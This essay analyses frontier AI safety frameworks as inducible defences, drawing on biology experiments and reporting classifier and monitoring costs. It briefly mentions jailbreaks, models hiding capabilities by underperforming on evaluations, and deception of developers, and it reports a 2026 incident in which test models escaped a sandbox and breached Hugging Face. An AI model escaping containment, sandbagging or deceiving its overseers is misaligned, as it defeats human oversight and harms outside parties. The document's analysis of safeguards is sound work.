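# Capability-triggered AI safeguards as inducible defence

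## Defence on demand in organisms and in AI safety policies

Capability-triggered safeguards are protective measures that an AI developer promises to have in place once one of its models reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. They are not required for models below that level. The promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Deployment safeguards protect against harmful use of a model that people can access. The model refuses certain requests, separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs, and staff check accounts. Security safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, and against unauthorised access to or from the systems that run it.

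Many organisms defend themselves only after some sign of danger, for example by growing a spine or producing a toxin. Biologists have worked out when this serves an organism better than a permanent defence, and their conditions offer a way to examine AI developers' promises to add safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities.

### Constitutive and inducible defence

A constitutive defence, such as skin, is always present. An inducible defence is one that an organism builds or switches on only after a signal of danger, called the cue. Antibodies are inducible because the body makes them in response to an infection. Boots and Best (2018), in *The evolution of constitutive and induced defences to infectious disease*, point out that a constitutive defence burdens the organism even in the absence of disease, whereas most of the burden of an inducible defence comes when it is used. They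 present this only as a useful generalisation, because maintaining the capacity to respond may also be a burden. Most hosts have both kinds of defence.

The same distinction appears in research on predators and prey. *The Ecology and Evolution of Inducible Defenses* (Tollrian and Harvell, 1999) brought together previously separate research on animals and plants. Constitutive defences tend to evolve where enemies are almost always present, and inducible ones where predation is inconsistent but sometimes severe. Inducible defences also require a reliable cue and a quick response.

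Much of the evidence comes from water fleas, small freshwater crustaceans of the genus *Daphnia*. One species, *Daphnia longicephala*, is eaten by backswimmers, insects that hunt by sight and pick out larger prey. A feeding backswimmer releases kairomones into the water. Kairomones are chemicals from one species that benefit members of another species that detect them. A water flea that detects the backswimmer's kairomones grows a tall crest on its head and a longer tail spine.

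Weiss, Leimann and Tollrian (2015), in *Predator-induced defences in Daphnia longicephala*, timed this response. They introduced the chemicals at each of five successive instars (the stages between moults) and measured the animals as they grew. The water fleas became sensitive to the cue in their second instar, and none had a crest before the fourth. Animals that met the cue in their third instar had a crest in the fifth, and those that met it in the fourth had one in the sixth. The crest takes two moults to appear because the next shell is already forming under the present one when the cue arrives, and it is too late to change its shape. Young animals moult about once a day, so Weiss and colleagues put the delay at 48 hours at most. Older animals would presumably wait longer, since the moulting times in the paper show that their instars last about two days.

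They also tested what happens when the sensor fails by putting underwater glue over the first antennae of water fleas. Surrounded by the cue, these animals grew no crest on schedule. They shed the glue with their old shell at the next moult, and two moults later they had crests. Glue on the tip of the snout had no such effect. An animal that is able to grow a crest can thus go undefended because it failed to detect the danger, an error called a miss. The opposite error, a false alarm, triggers the defence when there is no danger.

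False alarms matter because crests take resources to build. Barry (1994), in *The costs of crest induction for Daphnia carinata*, found that building the crest took resources worth 60 eggs over a lifetime in this related species. Crested animals began to reproduce later and fewer of them survived, though they partly compensated by growing larger and producing more eggs in their later broods. These effects probably vary between species, since in the timing experiment on *D. longicephala*, animals with and without the cue matured on the same day.

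The value of a cue depends on how hard it is to fake or suppress. *Sensory Ecology of Predator-Induced Phenotypic Plasticity* (Weiss, 2019) describes the chemical cue, or kairomone, that the water flea *Daphnia pulex* detects from one of its predators, the larva of the phantom midge. During digestion, the larva joins fatty acids to the amino acid glutamine, apparently to store nitrogen, and it releases the resulting compounds when it expels the remains of a meal. Its metabolism needs these compounds, so it cannot easily stop making them. Only feeding larvae produce them, so their presence means that a predator is hunting nearby.

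Cues can be specific as well. Diel, Rabus and Laforsch (2021), in *Pricklier with the proper predator?*, raised *D. longicephala* either with backswimmers or in water that had held a small fish. Those raised with backswimmers grew large crests. The fish water caused no statistically significant change in crest size but did lengthen the tail spine. This specificity helps the prey, because the wrong body shape for the predator present can leave an animal worse off than if it had not responded.

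### If-then commitments

The AI counterpart is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a stated capability, then stated safeguards will be in place. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the idea most fully, and its author claims to have helped develop it in 2023. In the primer's version, the developer also promises to delay deployment or development, if necessary, until the safeguards are ready.

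The primer's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon. Few people have the expertise to do this unaided, but a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would enable more people to do it, perhaps many more. The developer therefore sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the commitment calls for stronger safeguards. In this example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

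Both halves are necessary. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round this training. Even a model that no one could jailbreak would be unsafe if stolen, because whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing.

To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, the developer runs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could carry out a specified kind of severe harm or give serious help with it. The ideal test would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. That test would be too dangerous to run, so developers rely on safer and easier substitutes, and use the results as the cue for safeguards.

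The primer gives a reason close to the biological one for not protecting every model to the higher standard. The safeguards are difficult and costly, and a model without the capability does not pose the risk they address. A conditional promise also suits people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects the capability soon can expect the safeguards soon, while someone who doubts it will ever arrive can expect little to be required beyond the testing. But the first person gets the safeguards when they are needed only if the test detects the capability in time.

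When the primer appeared, its author thought that even the best models probably lacked the capability. OpenAI has since judged that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, a finding that the testing organisation METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The example remains standard, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a version of it in which the safeguards are enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The report also describes a step that water fleas lack, in which developers who have added safeguards commonly assess the risk that remains, often with the help of red-teaming, where testers try to break the defences.

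METR introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came in 2024. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists these three policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below those thresholds. The companies were to have their frameworks ready for a summit in France in early 2025. More than half of the frameworks that existed by November 2025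 dated from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Twelve companies had such policies when METR listed them in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. Of the other eight Seoul signatories, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had published nothing by the time of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

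METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies but capability thresholds in only nine. It found no thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, so these lack the trigger that would make them if-then commitments in the strict sense.

### The two side by side

| | Water flea | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | The animal itself | The developer |
| Attacker | Backswimmer | People who misuse the model, people who steal its weights, or a model that acts without authorisation |
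| Cue | Chemicals from a feeding backswimmer | Mainly the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Defence | Crest and longer tail spine | Deployment and security safeguards |
| Cost | Fewer resources for eggs, later reproduction, lower survival (measured in *D. carinata*) | Money and staff time, refusals of harmless requests, slower releases |
| Delay | Two moults, or about 48 hours in young animals | Time to detect the capability, then to build, test and install the safeguards |

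The analogy is weakest at the cue that triggers the defence. A kairomone comes from the predator and carries information about it, whereas an evaluation examines the model and shows what an attacker could do with it, whether or not an attacker is present. Developers who make if-then commitments in effect assume that attackers exist and watch for models that would give them the means they lack. Water fleas offer a partial parallel. *D. longicephala* grows no crest in its first three instars, when it is too small to interest backswimmers, which hunt large prey by sight. A developer is somewhat like a water flea that lives in a pond where backswimmers are always present and becomes more exposed to them as it grows.

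The defender's row also leaves out a difference in who is harmed when the defence is missing. A water flea uses its own resources to grow a crest and dies without one. A developer pays for its safeguards, but most victims of a biological weapon would be people outside the company.

The three attackers also meet the defence at different times. People who misuse a model need access to it, and the developer decides when they get it. If the safeguards are late, the developer can delay the release, which loses it time and revenue but leaves the public no more exposed. Thieves can act before the release because the weights exist from training onwards, possibly before anyone has finished testing what the model can do. Deployment safeguards are of no use once the weights have been stolen. Under Anthropic's original policy, the aim of the ASL-3 safeguards, the level it attached to this sort of capability,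 was that non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights and states should be able to do so only at significant expense.

Some policies cover the risk that a model itself acts without authorisation. It could copy itself across servers and keep itself running, or deceive its developers by appearing aligned under observation while pursuing other goals. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, and Naver and xAI include loss of control among their risks. This case is unusual because the model being evaluated would also be the attacker. A midge larva cannot avoid releasing the chemicals that reveal its presence, but a model capable of deception might be able to hide its abilities by underperforming on a test.

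The rule that links cue to defence is also much less settled in a company than in a crustacean. A biologist who knows the instar in which a young *D. longicephala* meets the cue can predict when its crest will appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of the twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders have difficulty predicting what a company will decide, or determining afterwards whether it kept them. Companies can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did extensively in 2026. Zhu compared successive versions of several frameworks and found that 75% of the material changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently, though it would take a lot of miscoding to reverse so large a majority. California requires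 large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially modifying a framework, but that does not require them to list what they changed.

*The parallels between natural and artificial intelligence safety*, by Baldi and Segerie, compares the layers of protection around human behaviour, from genetic safeguards and parental guidance to law enforcement, with their counterparts in AI. A Nautilus article, *Mother Nature's 7 Lessons for a Safer World*, is closer to the present subject. It applies the trade-offs of natural defences to human security, including where to set a trigger and how to avoid a response that does more damage than the threat. Anthropic modelled its policy on the US government's biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the material it handles. But no published work appears to test if-then commitments against the conditions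 that favour inducible defence. The comparison with inducible defence is an analytical frame, and the companies do not claim to have based their policies on it.

The analogy with inducible defence turns a general worry about conditional promises into two questions. The first is whether the cues are reliable enough. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from a model's help to a weapon. The second is whether an attacker could reach the undefended target during the induction delay, the time between when a defence is needed and when it works. Google DeepMind's first framework allowed for a model reaching the company's evaluation thresholds before the safeguards were ready. In that case, it proposed pausing further deployment or development, or adding other precautions, options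 that a water flea caught between moults does not have.

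## When defence on demand beats constant defence

### Harvell's conditions

Harvell (1990, *Parasitology*), in *The evolution of inducible defence*, reviewed how animals from sponges to vertebrates respond to parasites. Most inducible defences start only when the stimulus passes a threshold, and they grow stronger as the stimulus does. Many also have memory, so they respond faster or more strongly to a second encounter. The review concludes that four conditions favour the evolution of such defences: attacks are intermittent and unpredictable, cues are reliable, the defence itself lowers the host's fitness, and hosts gain from a "camouflaged" defence because parasites adapt to it more slowly.

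Boots and Best point out that if defence had no drawbacks, every individual should have as much of it as possible all the time. The greater the drawbacks, the more an organism benefits from doing without defence when there is little threat.

That saving requires quiet periods. An animal that meets its enemy every day would need its defence on every day anyway, so it would gain nothing from maintaining a sensor and delaying its defence until the sensor responded. Unpredictability also matters, because if attacks came on a fixed schedule, say every spring, an organism could raise its defence by the calendar. Sensing is worthwhile when an organism can't predict the date of an attack but can detect the attack when it comes.

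Hence the need for reliable cues, since misses and false alarms both eat into what the organism saves by not defending itself constantly.

Camouflage affects how the attacker evolves. When every host has the same defence all the time, a parasite variant that can overcome it has an advantage in every host it enters. The variant has little advantage, and spreads slowly, if the defence is usually absent. The benefit to hosts builds up over many parasite generations, so it is hard to weigh against one host's losses in a single season.

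Harvell drew these conditions from a survey of published work. They are plausible and fit the cases, but it takes a model to work out how rare attacks must be, or how burdensome the defence, before waiting for a cue is better than constant defence.

### A minimal cost model

The model below is illustrative. It is much simpler than the published ones, and its numbers are arbitrary.

Divide time into periods, and let *p* be the probability of an attack in any one of them. Keeping the defence on for a period costs *c*. An organism with an inducible defence pays *m* in every period for the machinery that senses the cue. When an attack comes it also pays *c* to run the defence, and it suffers damage *D* before the defence works. The average costs per period are then:

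- constant defence: *c*
- inducible defence: *m* + *p*(*c* + *D*)

Inducible defence is cheaper when *m* + *p*(*c* + *D*) < *c*, which rearranges to

*p* < (*c* − *m*) / (*c* + *D*).

Take *c* = 10 and *m* = 1. Constant defence costs 10 per period however often attacks come. The cost of inducible defence depends heavily on the damage done during the delay:

| Damage during the delay (*D*) | Inducible defence wins when *p* is below | Its cost at *p* = 0.01 | Its cost at *p* = 0.10 | Its cost at *p* = 0.25 |
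|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 11.1 | 102 | 253.5 |

When the delay lets through damage worth twice the cost of the defence, an organism can be attacked in more than a quarter of all periods and still do better by waiting for the cue. When the damage is a hundred times the cost, even one attack in a hundred periods is too many for waiting to be the better choice. Rearranging the formula gives the largest *D* an organism can take before constant defence becomes better, which is (*c* − *m*)/*p* − *c*. This limit is 80 with one attack in ten periods and 890 with one in a hundred.

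The model depends on several assumptions, the most generous being that either defence protects completely once it is on. It also assumes that the cue produces no misses or false alarms, and that an attack lasts no longer than its period, after which the organism can switch the defence off at no cost. Attackers are assumed not to respond to the defence, so *p* is the same whichever kind the organism has, and camouflage has no value. Finally, the model compares average costs, so it treats one loss of 1,000 as equivalent to a hundred losses of 10.

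The comparison also leaves out the option of having no defence. If an undefended attack does damage *L*, the expected loss without any defence is *pL* per period, and an inducible defence is worth having only if *p* is above *m*/(*L* − *c* − *D*). With *L* = 100 and *D* = 20, that lower limit is about 0.014. An organism should therefore go undefended if *p* is below 0.014, use an inducible defence if *p* is between 0.014 and 0.30, and defend itself constantly if *p* is higher. As *D* approaches *L*, the middle range shrinks and then disappears, because a defence that arrives after most of the damage is done prevents too little to justify its sensor.

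*D* combines the length of the delay with the harm done per day during it, although theorists of time lags treat the two separately. A slow defence may be good enough against an attacker that does harm slowly.

### When infection rates respond to the defence

Clark and Harvell (1992) also presented a "minimal model", in *Inducible defenses and the allocation of resources*. Boots and Best group it with other research, mostly on predators and their prey, that explains inducible defences by variability in the environment. In the cost model, *p* represents that variability. Boots and Best object that the earlier models consider only what a defence does for the individual that has it. The same objection applies to the cost model, because it assumes that no defence can change *p*.

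With an infectious disease, *p* depends on how many other hosts are infected. A host whose constitutive defence keeps the parasite out never passes it on, while a host with an induced defence becomes infected but recovers sooner, so it passes the parasite on for a shorter time. The defences common in a population therefore affect how much disease there is, which in turn affects which defence is worth having.

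Boots and Best built this loop into a standard epidemic model with susceptible and infected hosts. In their model, constitutive defence lowers the chance of infection, but every host that has it produces fewer offspring. Induced defence speeds recovery and harms only infected hosts, whose own immune response raises their risk of death. Each further unit of either defence does more harm than the last. Boots and Best then introduced a rare mutant with slightly more or less of one defence, checked whether it would spread, and repeated this until no mutant could.

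Some results match the simple model. When the parasite stops its host from reproducing, crowded populations evolve more constitutive defence and sparse ones depend more on induced defence. Other results would be hard to predict from the model. More lethal parasites select for more of both defences in roughly constant proportion, although the stronger immune response then kills many of the infected hosts. If the parasite also prevents reproduction, greater lethality increases only the induced defence. Long-lived hosts favour constitutive defence against parasites that prevent reproduction, whereas short-lived hosts favour it against parasites that do not.

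The rule that more frequent attack favours constant defence has an exception here. Against parasites that prevent reproduction, investment in constant defence peaks at low to intermediate transmission rates and then declines, because the defence becomes less worthwhile at high rates. The effect is small, but the cost model cannot produce it because it assumes that a constant defence always works.

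The damage done during the delay also matters in Boots and Best's model. They call it the "fundamental cost" of induced defence and the main force acting on its evolution, and argue that many of their conclusions would hold even if using the defence cost nothing. The cost model gives a similar result when the damage is large. If running the inducible defence is free, the limit on *p* becomes (*c* − *m*)/*D*. This raises the limit from 0.30 to 0.45 for *D* = 20 but leaves it at 0.009 for *D* = 1,000.

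Their 2018 model has a constant environment and a single strain of parasite, so it leaves out the intermittent and unpredictable attacks that Harvell lists. In earlier models with uncertainty about the dose of parasites and how fast they grow, hosts often did best with a mixture of both defences. The parasites in the 2018 model also do not evolve. *The coevolution of parasite virulence and host investment* (Best, Guth and Boots, 2025) removes that restriction.

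Theft of a model's weights does not spread from one developer to the next like an infection, so these particular results do not transfer to AI, but the general point may still apply. If safeguards deter attackers or send them to a less protected company, *p* depends on the defence, and a developer cannot infer it from past attacks.

### Bacteria and their viruses

Biologists can test the effect of exposure directly in bacteria, which evolve within days. *Parasite exposure drives selective evolution of constitutive versus inducible defense* (Westra et al., 2015) reports experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The bacterium can become resistant in two ways. A mutation can alter the pilus, a hair-like structure on the cell surface, so that the phage can no longer attach, but this change reduces the bacterium's fitness all the time.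 The cell can also acquire immunity through CRISPR, which stores short pieces of viral DNA in the genome and uses them to recognise and destroy the same virus when it returns. In this species, CRISPR immunity measurably reduces fitness only during infection.

Westra's prize lecture, *Evolution and Ecology of CRISPR-Cas*, describes how the group grew bacteria with phages in a rich medium and in a poor one. Altered surfaces prevailed in the rich medium, where bacteria and phages were both dense, and CRISPR was much more common in the poor one. Since the nutrients might have caused the difference, the group also varied the bacteria's exposure to phages. They added ten million phages to either 60 microlitres or 6 millilitres of culture with the same density of bacteria, which made the phages a hundred times more concentrated in the smaller volume. The University of Exeter's *Nature’s inbuilt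 immune defence could protect industrial bacteria from viruses* (2015) reports that bacteria exposed to many phages evolved the permanent surface change, while those exposed to few evolved CRISPR immunity.

They also mixed equal numbers of CRISPR-immune bacteria and surface mutants and let them compete in the presence of phages. The CRISPR-immune bacteria did better at low phage densities and the surface mutants at high ones. This is the most direct evidence that the better defence depends on when each one reduces fitness, because both types start with resistance and differ mainly in that timing. Chabas, van Houte and colleagues got a similar result by repeatedly adding bacteria that had no resistance. Infections became more frequent, and the population shifted from CRISPR-immune bacteria to surface mutants.

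*Transient eco-evolutionary dynamics early in a phage epidemic* (Watson, Pursey and colleagues, 2023) puts the two costs into equations. If sensitive bacteria reproduce at rate *r*, surface mutants reproduce at *r*·e^(−*k*), where *k* (the paper uses a different letter) is the fixed cost of the altered surface. CRISPR-immune bacteria reproduce at *r*·e^(−*τaV*), where *V* is the density of phages, *aV* is the rate at which a cell meets them, and *τ* is the harm each encounter does to an immune cell. CRISPR immunity is better as long as *V* is below *k*/(*τa*). Similarly, in the cost model, defence on demand is better as long as exposure multiplied by the harm per attack stays below the standing cost of constant defence.

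The same paper qualifies this, because a bacterium has to acquire a resistance before selection can favour it. Surface mutations arise when cells copy their DNA, whether or not phages are present, but a cell can acquire CRISPR immunity only by being infected. Whichever resistance becomes common first also reduces the number of phages, which makes acquiring the other less advantageous.

Watson and colleagues tested this by starting cultures with different numbers of bacteria, so that some had to multiply many more times than others to fill the medium. In the cultures that multiplied most, 77% of the sampled bacteria had altered surfaces, while in those that multiplied least, 51% had CRISPR immunity. The group then varied the initial dose of phages and found nearly the opposite of what the cost argument suggests. After one day, the share of sampled bacteria with CRISPR immunity was 9% with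 ten phages per millilitre, 59% with a thousand, and 70% with a hundred thousand. Surface mutants became roughly as common as CRISPR-immune bacteria only under the heaviest exposure.

The dose experiment is compatible with the argument about how much each defence reduces fitness. Those reductions determine which resistance wins once both are available and the phages are numerous, while the supply of new resistance determines which one becomes established first, and that lead can last. But the experiment shows that more exposure does not always produce constant defence. *Resistance mutation supply modulates the benefit of CRISPR immunity against virulent phages*, by Wright, Lovell and colleagues (2026), reports that CRISPR immunity was not always beneficial to the same species of bacterium against a varied panel of phages, and that its effect on fitness differed greatly from phage to phage.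 Much of the earlier evidence comes from a single phage.

### Fruit flies under constant attack

In animals, the best evidence comes from fruit flies and a parasitic wasp that lays its eggs inside the flies' larvae. An infected larva responds by producing specialised blood cells called lamellocytes, which wrap the egg in layers and help to seal it in dark pigment. The wasp dies if this capsule forms in time; otherwise the wasp larva eats the fly.

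For *Constitutive activation of cellular immunity underlies the evolution of resistance to infection* (2020), Leitão, Arunkumar and colleagues caught 377 wild female flies and set up six populations of 200 flies each from their descendants. In three populations, wasps attacked the larvae in every generation, and only flies that had survived by encapsulating a wasp bred. The other three had no contact with wasps. After 33 generations, 76% of infected flies from the attacked populations survived, compared with 10% from the others.

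The flies might have evolved a stronger response, or they might have evolved a way around the venom that wasps use to suppress it. To find out which, the researchers injected larvae with a droplet of paraffin oil, which contains no venom. About half of the larvae from the attacked populations encapsulated the droplet, but very few from the other populations did.

In the attacked populations, gene activity in the blood cells of uninfected fly larvae already resembled that of ordinary larvae fighting an infection. All 173 genes whose activity changed by at least half after infection or selection changed in the same direction in both cases. The uninfected larvae also had three to five times as many immature lamellocytes as larvae from the populations that wasps had left alone, but these cells flattened into their final shape only after an infection. Twelve hours after an attack, larvae from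 the attacked populations had eight times the usual concentration of lamellocytes.

The flies had thus made the early part of an inducible defence permanent and kept the final part on demand. The cost model does not allow for this combination, because it treats a defence as either wholly permanent or wholly on demand. An organism can shorten its delay by building part of the defence in advance, which lowers *D* and raises *m*.

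Zhou, Arunkumar and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of constitutively active humoral immune defenses in Drosophila populations*, continued with the same six populations. After 56 generations, about half of the infected flies from the attacked populations encapsulated the wasp, compared with fewer than 10% of those from the other populations. This is lower than the earlier 76%, but the tests also differed. This one exposed larvae to three wasps for three hours, while the earlier one used one wasp for a day, as in the breeding procedure. One of the attacked populations stayed resistant when it was later bred without wasps for five generations, so the change was not simply a passing effect of the parents' exposure.

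This time the group studied the fat body, an organ similar to the liver that releases immune proteins into the blood. Many of the genes that normally respond to a wasp were partly active before any infection. After infection they became more active than in the other populations, and immune genes were already responding more strongly within two hours. Constant and inducible defence had therefore increased together in this organ. In the first study, by contrast, the permanent increase in the blood cells made their response to infection correspondingly smaller, so both groups ended up in much the same state.

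Zhou and colleagues attribute the shift to the time a larva needs to detect the wasp, change its gene activity and produce new cells. If that takes too long, a response that is always partly on kills more parasites. They think inducible defence is still better where infection is rare, because most larvae avoid the drawbacks of a defence they don't need.

The two papers are weaker independent confirmation than they appear, because both describe the same three attacked populations, which came from one collection of flies and faced one strain of wasp. An earlier experiment with a different wasp found no significant overlap between the genes that respond to infection and those that change under selection. Leitão and colleagues suggest that it may have missed changes in the blood cells because it analysed whole larvae, or that the genetic basis of resistance differs between the two wasps.

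### Rare and catastrophic attacks

None of these experiments tested rare attacks. The fly populations faced wasps in every generation or never, and the bacteria encountered phages at the start of the three days for which Watson and colleagues followed the cultures. The results support the claim that frequent attack can favour constant defence, but they do not show how frequent attacks must be for constant defence to become the better option. They also do not cover the case in the bottom row of the table, where an attack is improbable and the damage enormous.

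Evolution also works through losses that a society cannot accept. When a wasp kills a larva, other larvae survive to breed, and resistance spread through the fly populations because so many susceptible flies died. The cost model similarly gives large losses no special weight, since it averages them over many periods.

That averaging gives the wrong answer when one attack can destroy everything. Suppose constant defence reduces a population's growth to 0.90 of its undefended peacetime level, while the machinery for an inducible defence reduces it to 0.99. Suppose also that an attack kills the whole population before the inducible defence is ready. On average, inducible defence still looks better if attacks come in fewer than about 9% of periods. But the first attack ends the population, so over a long enough time no probability of attack above zero is acceptable. If 1% of the population survives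 an attack, averaging again gives a limit of about 9%, but compounding growth over good and bad periods, as happens in real populations, lowers the limit to about 2%.

The probability of an attack, *p*, is also much harder for an AI developer to know. In a laboratory the experimenter sets it, and in a pond natural selection has had countless generations to act on it. With *D* at 1,000, inducible defence is better under the cost model if *p* is 0.005, and constant defence is better if *p* is 0.02. A hundred periods without an attack would do little to distinguish the two, since such a run would occur 61% of the time at the lower probability and 13% of the time at the higher one. An AI developer has a far shorter record than that, and its models' capabilities change from one release to the next.

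The better choice also depends on who bears the damage. If a company would bear only a hundredth of a loss of 1,000, its own *D* is 10, and inducible defence is better for the company up to a probability of 0.45, even though it is better for everyone together only up to 0.009.

Finally, an AI developer's need for safeguards is unlikely to come and go as a predator does. Once a model can give serious help with a biological weapon, it keeps that ability, and the developer's later models will probably have it too. Waiting for the cue then saves the developer *c* − *m* in each period before the capability arrives and exposes the world to *D* once. After that, the safeguards stay on and cost the same under either policy. Waiting therefore costs less overall only if the capability is more than *D*/(*c* − *m*) periods away. With the same illustrative costs and a period of one month, this threshold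 is a little over two months if *D* is 20 and more than nine years if *D* is 1,000.

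## What AI safeguards cost while they are switched on

Safeguards have four kinds of drawback. They use computing power, refuse or interrupt legitimate requests, slow research through strict security, and set a developer back against its competitors. The smaller these drawbacks are, the less a developer gains by waiting for a trigger before it adds safeguards. Developers have published measurements of computing power and refusals, but mostly only descriptions of the effects on research and competition.

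### Classifiers that screen conversations

The best figures come from Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these classifiers in detail. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate them, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, then train two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the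 estimate passes a set level.

An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attack by outside testers, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The researchers then lengthened the list of harmless content, reset the classification thresholds and used smaller models as classifiers. An improved version for chemical weapons blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. When the list also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

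Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the successor needs by adding a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, which examines the question and answer together, so a false alarm from the probe leads to a second check rather than directly to a refusal. The arrangement is itself a small inducible defence, in which the probe is the sensor that triggers the separate classifier.

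Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing used (old system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (old system) | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
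| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The computing figures are percentages of what the old classifiers used, so the last design needs 3.5% as much computing as they did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the increase in the total computing needed to run Claude at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0.

The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, which matches a fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of conversations, and the 0.05% was the share of queries flagged during a month of real traffic. The table compares the designs more directly. In it, refusals fell by only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic also made all of these measurements itself.

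### Monitoring that follows agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its own research is more expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. It then monitored much more of its training and testing.

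The press reported that monitoring added an overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the figure and defines it as "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" (inference is running a model to produce output). The overhead varies substantially between workloads. In August the monitoring covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, along with all other use of Astra with tools.

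The 20% is therefore a share of the computing OpenAI monitors, not of all its computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates it as "a fifth of the machine". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored a quarter, the monitoring would add 5% to its total computing. A spokesperson said customers would not be charged for the monitoring.

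This system also starts with detectors that use little compute and escalates to ones that use more. It probably uses more compute than Anthropic's classifiers because it has to judge long series of actions, for example to tell whether an agent is trying to get round a restriction, and not just recognise a forbidden subject. The first stage does not always save compute. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that by late October the most advanced training runs skipped it and went straight to review by another AI model.

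The money OpenAI spends on the expanded system buys substantial warning time. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through it, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point.

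### Refusals fall on particular users

A safeguard with a low average refusal rate can still burden a few professions heavily. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced the number of biology questions passed to the less capable model by about 85% in its tests.

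The model still diverts many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using the model for professional biology and warns people in cybersecurity to expect frequent diversions. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges users for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has answered.

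Refusals can also damage trust. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologised for how it had handled safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and decided to make them visible to users. The company warned that the safeguards might produce more false alarms while it refined them.

Classifiers allow exceptions, and Anthropic has a programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, but some of it, such as facts about pathogens, also helps people develop vaccines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that removing all such material would "severely degrade" models for legitimate science, medicine and security.

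### Slower research and lost ground

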